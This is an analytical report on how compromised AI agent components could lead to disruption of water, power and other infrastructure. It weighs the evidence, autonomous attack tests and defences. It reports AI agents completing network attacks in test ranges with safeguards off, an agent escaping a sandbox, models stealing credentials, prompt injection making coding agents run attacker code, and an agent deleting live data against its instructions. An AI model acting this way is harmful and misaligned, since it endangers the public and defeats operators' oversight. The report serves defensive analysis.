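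Recent attackers could disrupt water companies through exposed controllers, so they had little reason to attempt a longer route through an AI agent. Their attacks are fairly good evidence of what attackers have needed so far, but much weaker evidence that the longer route cannot work.

The strength of the evidence depends on what share of attacks through agent components would become public. Suppose that investigators trace and publicise one in ten, and that each case is independent. If there had been five attacks, the chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.9⁵, or 59%. After 20 attacks, it would be 12%. If only one in a hundred became public, the chance after 20 attacks would be 82%. The true share is unknown, so the lack of known cases makes a large wave of these attacks unlikely but can't rule out a few.

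The share is probably low. An operator cannot keep records for a modem it does not know about. The FBI and the NSA urge operators to turn on logging for the equipment around their controllers, which suggests that many have not done so. Even good records can be misleading, because attackers have used genuine engineering software and disguised their scripts as monitoring tools.

Evidence of an AI system's role in an attack may be even harder to recover. Investigators know what Claude did in Monterrey because Gambit obtained the attacker's material. From the utility's records alone, they might have seen a break-in on the office network and many failed logins, but not why the attacker chose that server. Tracing an attack to a hostile skill would require similarly detailed records of the skill and the agent.

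CERT-EU named the European Commission as a victim and explained how the attackers got in. The FBI's advisory and its joint alert with the EPA name none of the utilities, so readers cannot check whether any of them also used a compromised library or connector.

The public record is more likely to include attacks that stop a pump than attacks that leave everything running. In Braham, an operator saw the fault and the city had to tell residents. If an attacker used an agent's credentials to enter a control system quietly, perhaps to keep access for a future conflict, staff would have no such obvious fault to notice.

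As of 2026, attackers have probably also had few opportunities to reach a controller through an agent component, since there is little evidence that operators let language models control equipment. If operators connect more agents to their control systems, the absence of cases so far will become a poorer guide to the risk.

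## How hard is it to get from a compromised agent to a disrupted service?

Disrupting a service through a compromised agent is probably still hard at most operators, but AI has made part of the route much easier. An attacker who controls a component on an office computer has to gain wider access, cross into the control systems, and then change something that matters to customers. AI models can now gain wider access in a test network without human help. There is less evidence about the later stages. Some services can stop even if the attacker never reaches the control systems.

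### Barriers between the office and the machinery

Network segmentation is usually the first obstacle. At the water treatment works described earlier, an intruder with an office worker's password could read every chlorine report but could not change the dose. The Monterrey attacker reached only the login page of a gateway between the office and control networks.

An attacker who reaches a plant's control systems still needs to know how that plant works. The same model of PLC might run a pump at one plant and a filter at another, and changing values at random is more likely to cause a brief fault than a long outage. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, argues that attackers have to understand the physical process, such as what would make a generator overload, as well as the software. Even governments have needed a long time to do this. By BlueDot's account, Russia's attackers spent more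 than six months inside the Ukrainian electricity grid's network to prepare an attack that lasted 30 minutes, and the Triton attack took two years.

Many dangerous processes have a separate safety controller, or a mechanical device such as a relief valve, that acts when pressure or temperature gets too high, whatever the main controller is doing. An attacker who wants to cause physical damage has to defeat this safeguard as well as the main controller. The Triton malware targeted the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, but they shut the process down, which led to the discovery of the attack.

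Safety equipment protects people and machinery better than it protects the service, because a safe shutdown still interrupts the service. The equipment also has to be independent of the controller. In the Iranian-affiliated campaign, the attackers overrode one victim's safety limits by changing the controller's program.

Staff can often run equipment by hand, as they did in Plymouth, Minnesota, in July 2026, but many organisations could not keep this up for long. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. Some of the others could presumably keep part of their service running.

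Long preparation also gives defenders time to notice an intruder. The average time between a break-in and its detection fell from 16 days in 2023 to 10 days in 2024, according to figures in the American Security Project's *Cloud of War*, a think-tank report on AI and US infrastructure. An attacker who needed six months would have to stay hidden for much longer than average. But the same report says the Chinese group Volt Typhoon once remained in the US electric grid for 300 days.

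### Ways around the barriers

Segmentation often has gaps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that attackers' AI agents spread through "flat" networks, which have few internal boundaries, and through accounts with more access than they need. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT*, by the consultant Patrick Miller, summarises these findings. The findings cover organisations in general, so they don't show how many utilities have a flat network between the office and the plant.

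Attackers can also get through by way of suppliers. A contractor who maintains pumps remotely needs a permitted route across the boundary. An attacker who takes over the contractor's computer, or an agent running on it, may be able to use that route without breaking through the segmentation. The American Security Project cites figures from the telecoms company Verizon in which nearly 30% of breaches in 2024 began in outside cloud networks, twice the share of a year earlier.

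A recent case shows how quickly such attackers can move. Microsoft linked a China-aligned group to a supply-chain compromise of ConnectWise, whose software IT contractors use to manage their customers' computers. From September 2026 the group used an AI attack framework, a ready-made set of tools run by an AI agent, to try to sign in to the Microsoft 365 accounts of more than 2,250 organisations. In several cases, Ampyx Cyber reports, the group had privileged access to cloud systems (stage three of the chain) less than three hours after first contact.

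AI may also supply the knowledge that attackers lack. Experts interviewed for *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) said that the expertise and effort needed to attack OT have often discouraged hackers, and that AI is dramatically lowering this barrier. In Monterrey, Claude recognised the industrial gateway for an attacker who showed no real knowledge of OT.

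The best evidence on this question comes from an experiment by the consulting firm Booz Allen, described in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026). In an isolated operational technology (OT) laboratory, AI models met every objective in eight scenarios, adapting when something blocked them and moving physical equipment. Starting from a compromise at the edge of the network, they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes.

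If the models could do the same in real plants, process knowledge would be a much weaker barrier than the Ukrainian and Saudi cases suggest. But depriving a town of water for a day is harder than moving a piece of equipment, because the attacker would also have to get past any independent safety equipment and stop staff from taking over by hand. Booz Allen sells security services to infrastructure operators, so it has a commercial interest in such findings.

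#### Colonial Pipeline

A service can also stop without anyone tampering with its controls. In May 2021, criminals put ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) on the office network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline as a precaution, and it stayed closed for about five days. US officials found no sign at the time that the ransomware had reached the control systems. Drivers still faced fuel shortages, and the company paid a ransom of $4.4 million.

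BlueDot writes that the ransomware attacked Colonial's "computerised equipment", which readers could take to mean the machinery that moves the fuel. The difference between business systems and that machinery matters because barriers around operational technology (OT) can't keep a service running if managers shut it down themselves. An attack through an agent component could also lead to a shutdown, for instance if criminals used a stolen connector token to enter a utility's billing system.

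### What have the UK's network tests found?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how far AI models can get by themselves through simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. The table shows its main results up to December 2026.

| Range | What it simulates | Model | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
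| The Last Ones | The same | A newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, April | None |
| Cooling Tower | The same | A newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | A well-protected company network | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | The same | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | The same | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

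AI models quickly got better at multi-step cyber attacks. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released up to February 2026. The best run completed 22 of the 32 steps in an attack on a company network, and no run completed more than 3 of the 7 steps in an attack on an industrial one. Giving a model ten times the computing budget improved its results by up to 59% and required no extra technical skill from the person running it. Two months later, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a task that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

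AISI meant Zero Energy to be much harder. Despite its name, it simulates a commercial research company, not an energy supplier. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI had deliberately left a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges but left none in this one. The models had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

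GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the range to "hold for a lot longer". The five hours in that headline is the time of the fastest run.

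#### Conditions of the Zero Energy test

The perfect scores depended on conditions that an attacker might not find in a real company:

- **No active defenders:** Automated protection ran on the computers, but no security staff or AI system responded to an attack.
- **Safeguards off:** AISI disabled the protections that normally limit a model's help with hacking. OpenAI tightened its own safeguards before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).
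- **Extra starting access:** A mistake in the network's set-up let the models reach internal systems that they should first have had to break into. They still had no login credentials.
- **A simplified network:** It was small, with no cloud services or real users. One group of Windows protections was off, and the software lacked the most recent security updates.

The network's small size could have helped or hindered the models, because a larger network offers more ways in but takes longer to search. AISI describes the results as a lower bound, since a bigger budget or a human helper might improve them.

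#### What the tests imply for stage three

These results make stage three look much easier than it did a year earlier. The set-up error is a serious flaw in a test of breaking in from outside, but it matters less here because a compromised component already gives the attacker a foothold. That foothold could in some ways be better than the models' starting point, since the component may inherit an employee's credentials, which the models lacked.

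The absence of defenders matters more. A run of 15.4 hours is about a sixteenth of the 10 days it takes on average to detect an intruder, so an attacker using such a model might finish before anyone noticed. But that average comes mostly from human intruders, and AI agents can be easy to spot. In one real intrusion, an agent checked its permissions in Amazon's cloud 27 times in 23 seconds, according to Google research cited by Ampyx Cyber. The NCSC also finds current AI-assisted attacks noisy, though it expects them to become stealthier.

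Criminals may also lack equally capable models without safeguards. The NCSC finds that they use cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The 12 successes out of 12 therefore don't make it nearly certain that a real attacker would pass stage three.

#### Why they say little about stage four

Zero Energy had no controllers or other industrial equipment, so its results cannot show whether the models could cross into OT. Cooling Tower is more relevant. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck on the range's ordinary IT sections, so the failure was not evidence that the OT had stopped it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version then succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

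Together with Booz Allen's experiment, this shows that some models can attack control systems in a simulation or laboratory. Cooling Tower was undefended, and the attacker already had access to the network. A real plant might have better network segmentation, older equipment that the model handles badly, or an engineer who sees a pump stop and restarts it by hand.

### Who expects AI to disrupt infrastructure, and why?

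Dragos is the most cautious. Its investigators have not observed attackers using autonomous AI to compromise and disrupt infrastructure in the way some commentators fear, and they find that current models offer no new capabilities specific to operational technology (OT). However, they think AI makes OT more visible to intruders already in the office network, which leaves defenders less time to react. They also expect firewalls, segmentation and software updates to become less effective on their own as models improve.

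This view is worth taking seriously because Dragos investigates real intrusions in industrial companies and would probably sell more if customers were more frightened. However, its main example is an intrusion that ended in February 2026, before any model had completed The Last Ones. Control systems can also have intruders even when few attacks use AI. Dragos's chief executive, Lee (2026), warns in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that adversaries are already operating inside industrial environments and that state-backed groups are mapping how physical processes are controlled. Such groups could be doing the same kind of slow preparation that made the attack on Ukraine's grid possible.

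The American Security Project expects far worse, arguing that AI agents are "rapidly becoming the tool of choice" for state-sponsored attacks on US infrastructure. Its main evidence is that users downloaded AI-assisted hacking tools from the Python registry PyPI more than 21.4 million times between March and September 2025. Monthly downloads rose from 2.6 million to 3.9 million over that period.

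These numbers do not support such a strong claim. Security staff use the same tools to test their own systems, as the think tank acknowledges, and download counts are a poor guide to the number of users, as with LiteLLM. The count also doesn't identify state-backed groups or their targets. The think tank cites more relevant evidence from an Anthropic report, which describes a criminal who used an AI agent against at least 17 organisations, including some in healthcare and the emergency services. But that case involved one criminal rather than a government, and targeting an organisation doesn't necessarily stop its service.

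Later events fit the think tank's forecast better than its own data did. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* announcement of November 2026 warns that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency's head, Richard Horne, expects the danger to come from old weaknesses that attackers can now find and exploit on a huge scale, not from new methods. At that point, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the number of flaws AI was uncovering.

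Three weeks later, the NCSC announced a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). CISA has responded to many incidents involving AI attack frameworks, including some in critical infrastructure. These cases are evidence that intruders can move faster once inside, but not that they are getting in through victims' own agents.

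Others think the route through an office is a distraction for now. Miller, writing for Ampyx Cyber, argues that operators should worry most about control devices that anyone can reach from the internet. Censys, which scans the internet, counted 134,000 exposed industrial control hosts. In its alert of 30 November, CISA says that AI frameworks change the speed and scale of attacks but not the tactics or the weaknesses exploited, which supports part of Miller's argument. An attacker with a faster tool could try more exposed devices.

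The evidence from 2026 supports this view best, since the attacks that disrupted water companies came through exposed controllers. But the Censys figure doesn't show how many of the devices control anything important. The argument could also weaken if operators take their controllers off the internet, because attackers would then have more reason to try to reach them through offices, suppliers and agents.

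### A worked example with invented probabilities

None of these sources gives a probability for the whole chain, and nobody has the data to calculate one. An example with invented numbers can still show which assumptions matter. Suppose there are 10,000 operators, and that each has the same chance of passing each stage in a given year once it has passed the stage before.

| Stage | Chance of passing it | Operators expected to get this far | The same, if the last two chances are 0.3 |
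|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Installs a compromised component | 0.05 | 500 | 500 |
| 2. The component serves the attacker | 0.3 | 150 | 150 |
| 3. The attacker gains wider access | 0.3 | 45 | 45 |
| 4. The attacker reaches control systems | 0.1 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| 5. The attack disrupts a service | 0.1 | 0.45 | 4.05 |

Multiplying the five chances gives 0.000045 for each operator, or 0.45 expected events a year across all 10,000, which is roughly one every two years. Raising each of the last two chances from 0.1 to 0.3 increases the expected number ninefold, to about 4 a year.

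People who disagree about the overall risk may therefore differ by only a factor of three on each of the last two stages. Someone impressed by Booz Allen's results might choose 0.3, while someone who gives more weight to Monterrey and to manual operation might choose 0.1 or less, and the available evidence cannot rule out either. If all five guesses were too low by a factor of three, the overall estimate would be too low by a factor of 243.

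AI progress at stage three would also make events more frequent, even if control systems stayed as hard to reach. If the chance of passing stage three rose from 0.3 to 0.9, the expected number of events would triple to 1.35 a year.

The calculation leaves out closures like Colonial Pipeline's, which skip stage four. In the original example, attackers gain wider access at 45 operators. If 2% of them shut down a service as a precaution, that would add 0.9 events a year, twice as many as occur through the control systems. Depending on how operators respond to a break-in, the barriers around OT might not be the main factor in how often services are disrupted.

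### Why a shared component makes events cluster

The expected number of events doesn't show how they are spread over time. If each operator uses different components, so that their risks are independent, an average of 0.45 events a year means a 36% chance of at least one event in any year, and two or more in the same year would be fairly unusual.

Now suppose all 10,000 operators depend on the same integration library, and attackers have a 5% chance of compromising it in a given year. Each operator still has a 5% chance of installing a compromised component, so the average stays at 0.45 events a year. But all the events now fall in an average of one year in 20, when every operator installs the compromised library. Multiplying 10,000 by the remaining four chances (0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1) gives 9 expected events in that year.

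| | Separate components | One shared component |
|---|---|---|
| Average events a year | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Chance of at least one event in a year | 36% | 5% |
| Expected events in a year when attackers compromise the shared component | Not applicable | 9 |

With the higher chances of 0.3 for the last two stages, the bad year would have 81 expected events.

Real operators use a mixture of shared and separate components, so the true values should fall between those in the two columns. Outcomes at the later stages can also be linked where operators share a model and its settings or a contractor's network set-up. Attackers' limited time used to reduce this effect, because a small group could not exploit hundreds of break-ins at once. TeamPCP partly got around that limit by selling access to other criminals, and AI agents that work through many networks at the same time could reduce it further.

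Several failures at once are also harder to repair than the same number spread over many years. A small water company that loses its controls might borrow engineers from a neighbour or call in the contractor who built the system. If nine companies lost theirs in the same week through the same software library, they could be competing for the same few people. Years without an event are also less reassuring when companies share components. In the example, the probability of ten years without an event would be about 1% if the risks were separate, but about 60% with one shared component.

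## Which defences break the chain, and what do governments recommend?

Defences exist for every stage of the chain, but researchers have measured the effect of only a few, mostly at the first two stages. For the later stages, the evidence comes mainly from incidents in which a defence worked or was missing. Western cyber security agencies say organisations can use agents for low-risk work if they have enough of these defences. The AI Now Institute, a US research group, advises against using agents in critical infrastructure at all.

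### Keeping compromised components out

A marketplace can verify its publishers' identities and require them to sign each component. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and it stops matching if anyone alters the files. The *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026) from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security, recommends rejecting unsigned skills. It also recommends that registries keep a public log of every skill they publish, update or delete.

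No one seems to have measured how many attacks signature checks would prevent, but past cases give some idea. Checking the publisher could have exposed postmark-mcp, which did not come from Postmark. A signature from Anthropic could have exposed the altered Claude Code extension in Cursor. In the LiteLLM case, the attackers used the company's own publishing credentials, so signing would have helped only if the company kept its signing key separate from them. The main weakness of signing is that a valid signature identifies the publisher but doesn't prove that the component is safe.

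Popularity is a poor substitute for these checks. OWASP suggests that marketplaces display install counts, but it also reports that five of the seven most downloaded skills on ClawHub were malware at the height of the ClawHavoc campaign.

Pinning protects against changes after approval only if the agent checks the installed code against the recorded fingerprint. The four agents with the Plugin4Shell flaw did not do this. Fingerprints would have protected users of Trivy's GitHub add-on, because the attackers could redirect its version labels but could not make their code match the old fingerprint. OWASP advises also recording fingerprints for every library that a component brings with it. This matters because some organisations received LiteLLM without choosing it.

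However, a fixed version also misses security fixes until someone approves the update. OWASP rates uncontrolled updates as a medium risk, which seems too low given how reliably harmful updates worked in tests by Kan and colleagues. But OWASP published its list five months before their study.

Scanning looks for hostile code or instructions before installation. In the test by Guo and colleagues, the scanner that caught the most malicious skills also raised many false alarms. Bhardwaj reports better results for SkillFortify, which compares what a skill could access with what it declares. On 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, it raised no false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, was 96.15%, so it caught 250 of the 270 malicious skills.

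The result may not carry over to a real marketplace. Although there were no false alarms among 270 harmless skills, the true rate could still be about 1%, or roughly 100 false alarms in a marketplace of 10,000 skills. The more advanced analysis, which traces how information moves through a skill, also found nothing that simple pattern matching had missed. Bhardwaj quotes Cisco's warning about its own scanner that "no findings does not mean no risk".

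### Limiting what a component can do

Narrow permissions reduce the damage when a bad component gets through. The organisation gives the agent only the access its task needs, and software outside the model enforces the limit. David C recommends that when a model processes material from someone, its permissions should drop to the level that person would have. An agent reading email from strangers would then lose access to any tool that a stranger should not be able to use.

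Written instructions to the model are not an adequate substitute for real limits on what it can do. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) describes an agent that deleted a company's live data even though its instructions told it not to run destructive commands. The main weakness of real limits is that they go out of date. If a system checks permissions only when it starts, an attacker may be able to use an approval that the organisation would no longer give.

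A sandbox isolates an agent only if people build it correctly. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) describes two failures by leading AI developers that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment through a previously unknown flaw. Three Anthropic models reached real systems and stole login credentials because a misunderstanding with an outside evaluator had left them connected to the internet. Both companies had relaxed some usual limits for these tests, so an ordinary office agent is less likely to try anything similar. Isolation also can't protect the accounts an agent needs for its work.

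One defence is to have a person approve consequential actions, such as deleting records or sending data outside the organisation. The agencies behind the Australian Signals Directorate guidance advise that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) argues that some cases need human judgement however good the model is. For example, whether a coding agent should install an unfamiliar package may depend on company policy.

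People may approve an agent's actions too readily. AI Now warns of "prompt fatigue", in which staff who face constant requests stop examining them, and of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists as a risk confident explanations that mislead people into approving harmful actions. There seems to be no good estimate of how often reviewers catch a real attack.

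### Making stolen credentials expire

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. The six agencies recommend that an organisation issue a new key for each job and let it expire when the job ends, rather than rely on a stored key that works for months.

The timing of past attacks suggests that short-lived credentials could help a great deal. The Drift attackers had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 but copied customers' data in August. Tokens that expired within a day would probably have been useless by then, unless the attackers could still obtain new ones. The attackers who returned to Trivy on 19 March used credentials that its maintainers had missed 18 days earlier.

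Credential expiry helps less against a fast attacker. The attackers who obtained the European Commission's cloud key began looking for further credentials the same day, and the AI-assisted group that Microsoft linked to China sometimes gained privileged cloud access in under three hours. An organisation also has to remove the compromised component, or its replacement credentials may be exposed too.

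### Protecting the plant and the service

Network segmentation can stop an intruder on the office network from reaching the plant. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) explains how to add AI without opening a new route into the plant. In this design, the plant pushes selected readings out to the office network, where the AI system analyses them without standing access to the plant.

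The Monterrey attacker failed at the gateway, which suggests that such barriers can work. By contrast, many of the water companies attacked in July 2026 had controllers that anyone could reach from the internet. The main weakness is the exceptions operators make, sometimes unknowingly. CISA reports that some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection, so a routine equipment upgrade could weaken the barrier. It advises operators to ask suppliers whether a product can run on site without an internet connection, and to keep the ability to turn its AI features on or off.

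OT monitoring compares the equipment's behaviour with a known safe state and alerts staff to differences. CISA recommends that operators also log the AI system's decisions under its own identity, which could help investigators distinguish an agent's actions from an employee's. False alarms are a serious weakness because they distract staff and can cause unnecessary shutdowns. False readings are another weakness. The Iranian-affiliated attackers, for example, altered what control-room screens displayed. CISA suggests training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses, which could also help them notice such tampering.

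Practised manual operation can keep a service going after the other defences have failed, as it did in Plymouth, Minnesota. However, few organisations in the SANS survey could fully sustain it for more than two days. CISA also warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment by hand.

### How much do several layers help?

OWASP writes that "no single control is sufficient". Several modest defences together might be enough, as the earlier example with invented probabilities shows. In that example, 10,000 operators would expect a total of 0.45 disruptions a year. If the operators halved an attacker's chance of passing each of the first three stages, the expected number would fall by a factor of eight, to about 0.056 a year, or one every 18 years. To achieve the same reduction at only one stage, a defence would have to stop seven-eighths of the attacks that used to pass that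 stage.

This works only if the defences fail independently. If one badly configured contractor account defeats two of the three improvements at every operator, the expected number falls only to 0.225. Three products that all depend on the same administrator's password may therefore give an organisation less protection than it thinks.

### The joint guidance of May 2026

CISA (2026) announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026, together with the NSA and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. According to Crowell & Moring, it is the first cyber security guidance from these five countries specifically about agents. The guidance divides the risks into five categories and gives a hypothetical example for each.

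| Category | What can go wrong | Example in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker takes over its identity | An attacker compromises a minor tool and can then approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The organisation sets the agent up insecurely | A company adds an outside scheduling tool without a thorough review, and an attacker uses it to reach billing and refunds |
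| Behaviour | The agent does something harmful or unexpected | An agent that installs security updates also deletes firewall logs because a malicious insider asks it to |
| Structural | A fault spreads between connected agents and tools | Overloaded agents accept false information, and one selects a malicious tool |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish why something happened | Several agents handle a payment, and the records do not show which one made the mistake |

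The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to critical systems. They also observe that agents already support mission-critical work in infrastructure and defence, so some operators apparently use them for more than this advice allows. Organisations should judge each action by its likely impact and whether they could reverse it, then extend an agent's independence gradually.

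Australia has since repeated the main points. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended giving agents minimal permissions and requiring human approval for sensitive actions, and in August it told individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks.

On outside components, the guidance warns that attackers may publish tools under names close to genuine ones, and that a compromised component can be very hard to detect. It recommends several controls:

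- Take components only from trusted sources, and keep a register of them.
- Let agents use only approved tools in approved versions, and check these regularly.
- Use a software bill of materials, a list of everything a product contains, when buying an agent.
- Describe tools in a standard format without persuasive language, because agents choose persuasively described tools more often.

Approving particular versions is probably the most useful of these. A company that had approved LiteLLM by name could still have installed the malicious release, which approving only earlier versions would have blocked. But the guidance contains dozens of recommendations and no measurements of their effect, so it gives a small water company little help in deciding where to start.

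### The principles for AI in control systems

Nine agencies from seven countries published CISA's principles on 3 December 2025. The agencies ask operators to understand AI, consider whether they need it in OT, establish clear responsibility for it, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely. They say an operator should first ask whether an established technology would do the job. They accept AI that gives advice more readily than AI that acts directly on equipment, because problems with the second kind can escalate before anyone notices. They advise operators to limit AI's direct control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to make sure they can return to ordinary automation or manual operation.

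These principles cover several kinds of AI. Predictive models typically run close to the machinery, while language models usually run in the business network on data exported from the plant. An operator that follows the principles would therefore keep most agents and their components on the business side of the barrier between that network and the plant.

### OWASP's lists for agents and skills

OWASP's list of ten risks for AI agents, published on 9 December 2025, covers hijacked goals, misused tools, abused identities and permissions, supply-chain weaknesses, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, misplaced human trust, and rogue agents. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write in their announcement that these risks are not theoretical, but they name an incident for only six of the ten.

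The list for skills is an early version, numbered 0.5. It gives each risk a severity and a main mitigation.

| Risk | Severity | Main mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | Critical | Signatures, registry scanning |
| Supply-chain compromise | Critical | Records of origin, public logs |
| Excessive permissions | High | Narrow, declared permissions |
| Insecure descriptions and settings | High | Automated checks of those files |
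| Unsafe loading of files | High | Safe file readers, sandboxes |
| Weak isolation | High | Sandboxes |
| Uncontrolled updates | Medium | Fixed versions, fingerprints |
| Poor scanning | Medium | Scanning of both behaviour and meaning |
| No governance | Medium | Inventories, audits, identity controls |
| Reuse on other platforms | Medium | A common format, fresh checks |

### Should infrastructure operators use agents at all?

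AI Now bases its opposition partly on a demonstration by its researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf, which The Hacker News (2026) covered in July. In the demonstration, a user asked Claude Code or Codex to check outside code for security problems, and the agent ran an attacker's code on the user's machine.

AI Now argues that developers cannot fix this within the model, because models cannot distinguish untrusted data from safe instructions. It therefore advises against using agents in cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure. More broadly, it opposes any agent that takes in untrusted data and can run arbitrary code, reach sensitive systems or inform safety-critical decisions.

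David C largely agrees with the diagnosis but not with the blanket conclusion. He advises designers to use ordinary software to restrict what a manipulated model can do. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit a language model. The two sides differ mainly on whether limits outside the model can make the risk small enough for infrastructure.

#### Evidence on outside limits

The best result for outside limits comes from Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*. In their system the model proposes actions and ordinary code authorises them:

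1. The model reads only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and commits to a list of actions that would change something.
2. It then looks up the information it needs, some of which may contain hostile text.
3. Before each action, the code checks that details such as the recipient or amount appear in the user's request. If they don't, the code blocks the action or asks the user.

In tests on 15 models, most of them small, none of 13,935 attacks succeeded with the defence in place, compared with 2,322 without it. But the defence also reduced the share of tasks the agents completed, from 50.2% to 29.0% under attack and from 59.4% to 28.1% with no attack. Larger models might plan better and have a smaller drop.

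Xu and colleagues also tested systems in which the model writes its own security rules. One of these, Progent, let 676 attacks through, which suggests that ordinary code should set the rules as well as enforce them.

CapLite assumes that the tools and their descriptions are trustworthy, so the test doesn't cover malicious components. The test is good evidence about malicious content that arrives through a trustworthy tool, but an organisation would still need isolation to protect against malicious code.

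*INFUSE* reports that two outside controls adapted from earlier systems, including Progent, produced no measurable gain in security, while models trained to resist prompt injection did better. The Progent version also reduced useful work by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which the paper gives figures. These findings about the controls apply only to the adapted versions, which restricted typed computer commands. CapLite may have done better partly because a payment tool has a clear recipient and amount to check, whereas a typed command can do almost anything.

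Benchmarks can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Xiang and colleagues point out that only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark used for CapLite, require an agent to change its plan or its security rules along the way. The benchmark's standard attacks do not adapt to the defence. Xu and colleagues added two kinds of attack aimed at their own design, and both failed.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) cites research in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences. One of them, spotlighting, marks untrusted text for the model but does not restrict the model's actions, so the result supports AI Now's doubts about fixing the model more than it weakens the case for limits imposed outside it. The paper proposes judging an agent by comparing it with one that carries out the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. A mathematical proof that hostile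 text adds nothing harmful would be more convincing than a benchmark score, at least under the conditions the proof assumes.

#### Which view fits which task?

AI Now's demonstration used standard installations in a mode where the agents approved their own commands. The result supports AI Now's advice about such set-ups, but not its broader claim that all commonly used protections would fail.

The disagreement matters little for the most and least dangerous uses. Few people on either side would let a language model change a controller's settings without supervision. A calendar assistant with access only to its user's calendar could do little damage even if an attacker controlled it completely, so external limits seem adequate there.

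Advisory tools such as CAISO's outage agents are harder to judge. Government guidance could allow them because analysts make the final decision. AI Now would presumably object if the agents read anything an outsider could alter, since the agents' output informs grid decisions. The arrangement seems defensible as long as analysts keep checking requests that the agents did not flag.

AI Now's advice is most convincing for coding agents, which often read outside material, run commands and hold cloud keys. External limits have the least support in this setting. Still, a ban at one water company would not remove agents from its suppliers or have prevented the attacks on exposed controllers.

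### Which duties are binding?

The joint guidance and OWASP's lists are only advice. CISA's principles and the UK's January 2025 Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI are also voluntary. Operators and software suppliers do have legal duties, but these come mostly from general cyber security laws that lawmakers did not write with agent components in mind. The table lists some of the main duties, with dates from the rules as originally adopted. Later amendments may have changed some of these dates.

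| Law or rule | Who must comply | Main duties | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and water | Manage cyber risks, including those from direct suppliers; give early warning of significant incidents within 24 hours | National laws due to apply from 18 October 2024 |
| EU: Digital Operational Resilience Act | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Manage risks from technology suppliers; test systems; report major incidents | 17 January 2025 |
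| EU: Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Report exploited flaws and severe incidents; later, build products securely and fix flaws | Reporting from 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
| UK: Network and Information Systems Regulations | Operators of essential services in energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure | Take proportionate security measures; report significant incidents within 72 hours | 10 May 2018 |
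| US: electricity reliability standard CIP-013 | Operators of the main power grid | Plan for supply-chain risks to important control systems | 1 October 2020 |
| US: America's Water Infrastructure Act | Community water systems serving more than 3,300 people | Assess risks, including to computer systems, and prepare an emergency plan | First deadlines in 2020 and 2021 |

These laws leave gaps that matter for agents. The Cyber Resilience Act covers commercial products, so an individual who publishes a free skill is probably not covered. The US electricity standard concerns systems that affect the grid, not an office AI assistant that could leak a password. The US water law does not require a risk assessment for a town as small as Braham, which has about 1,700 people.

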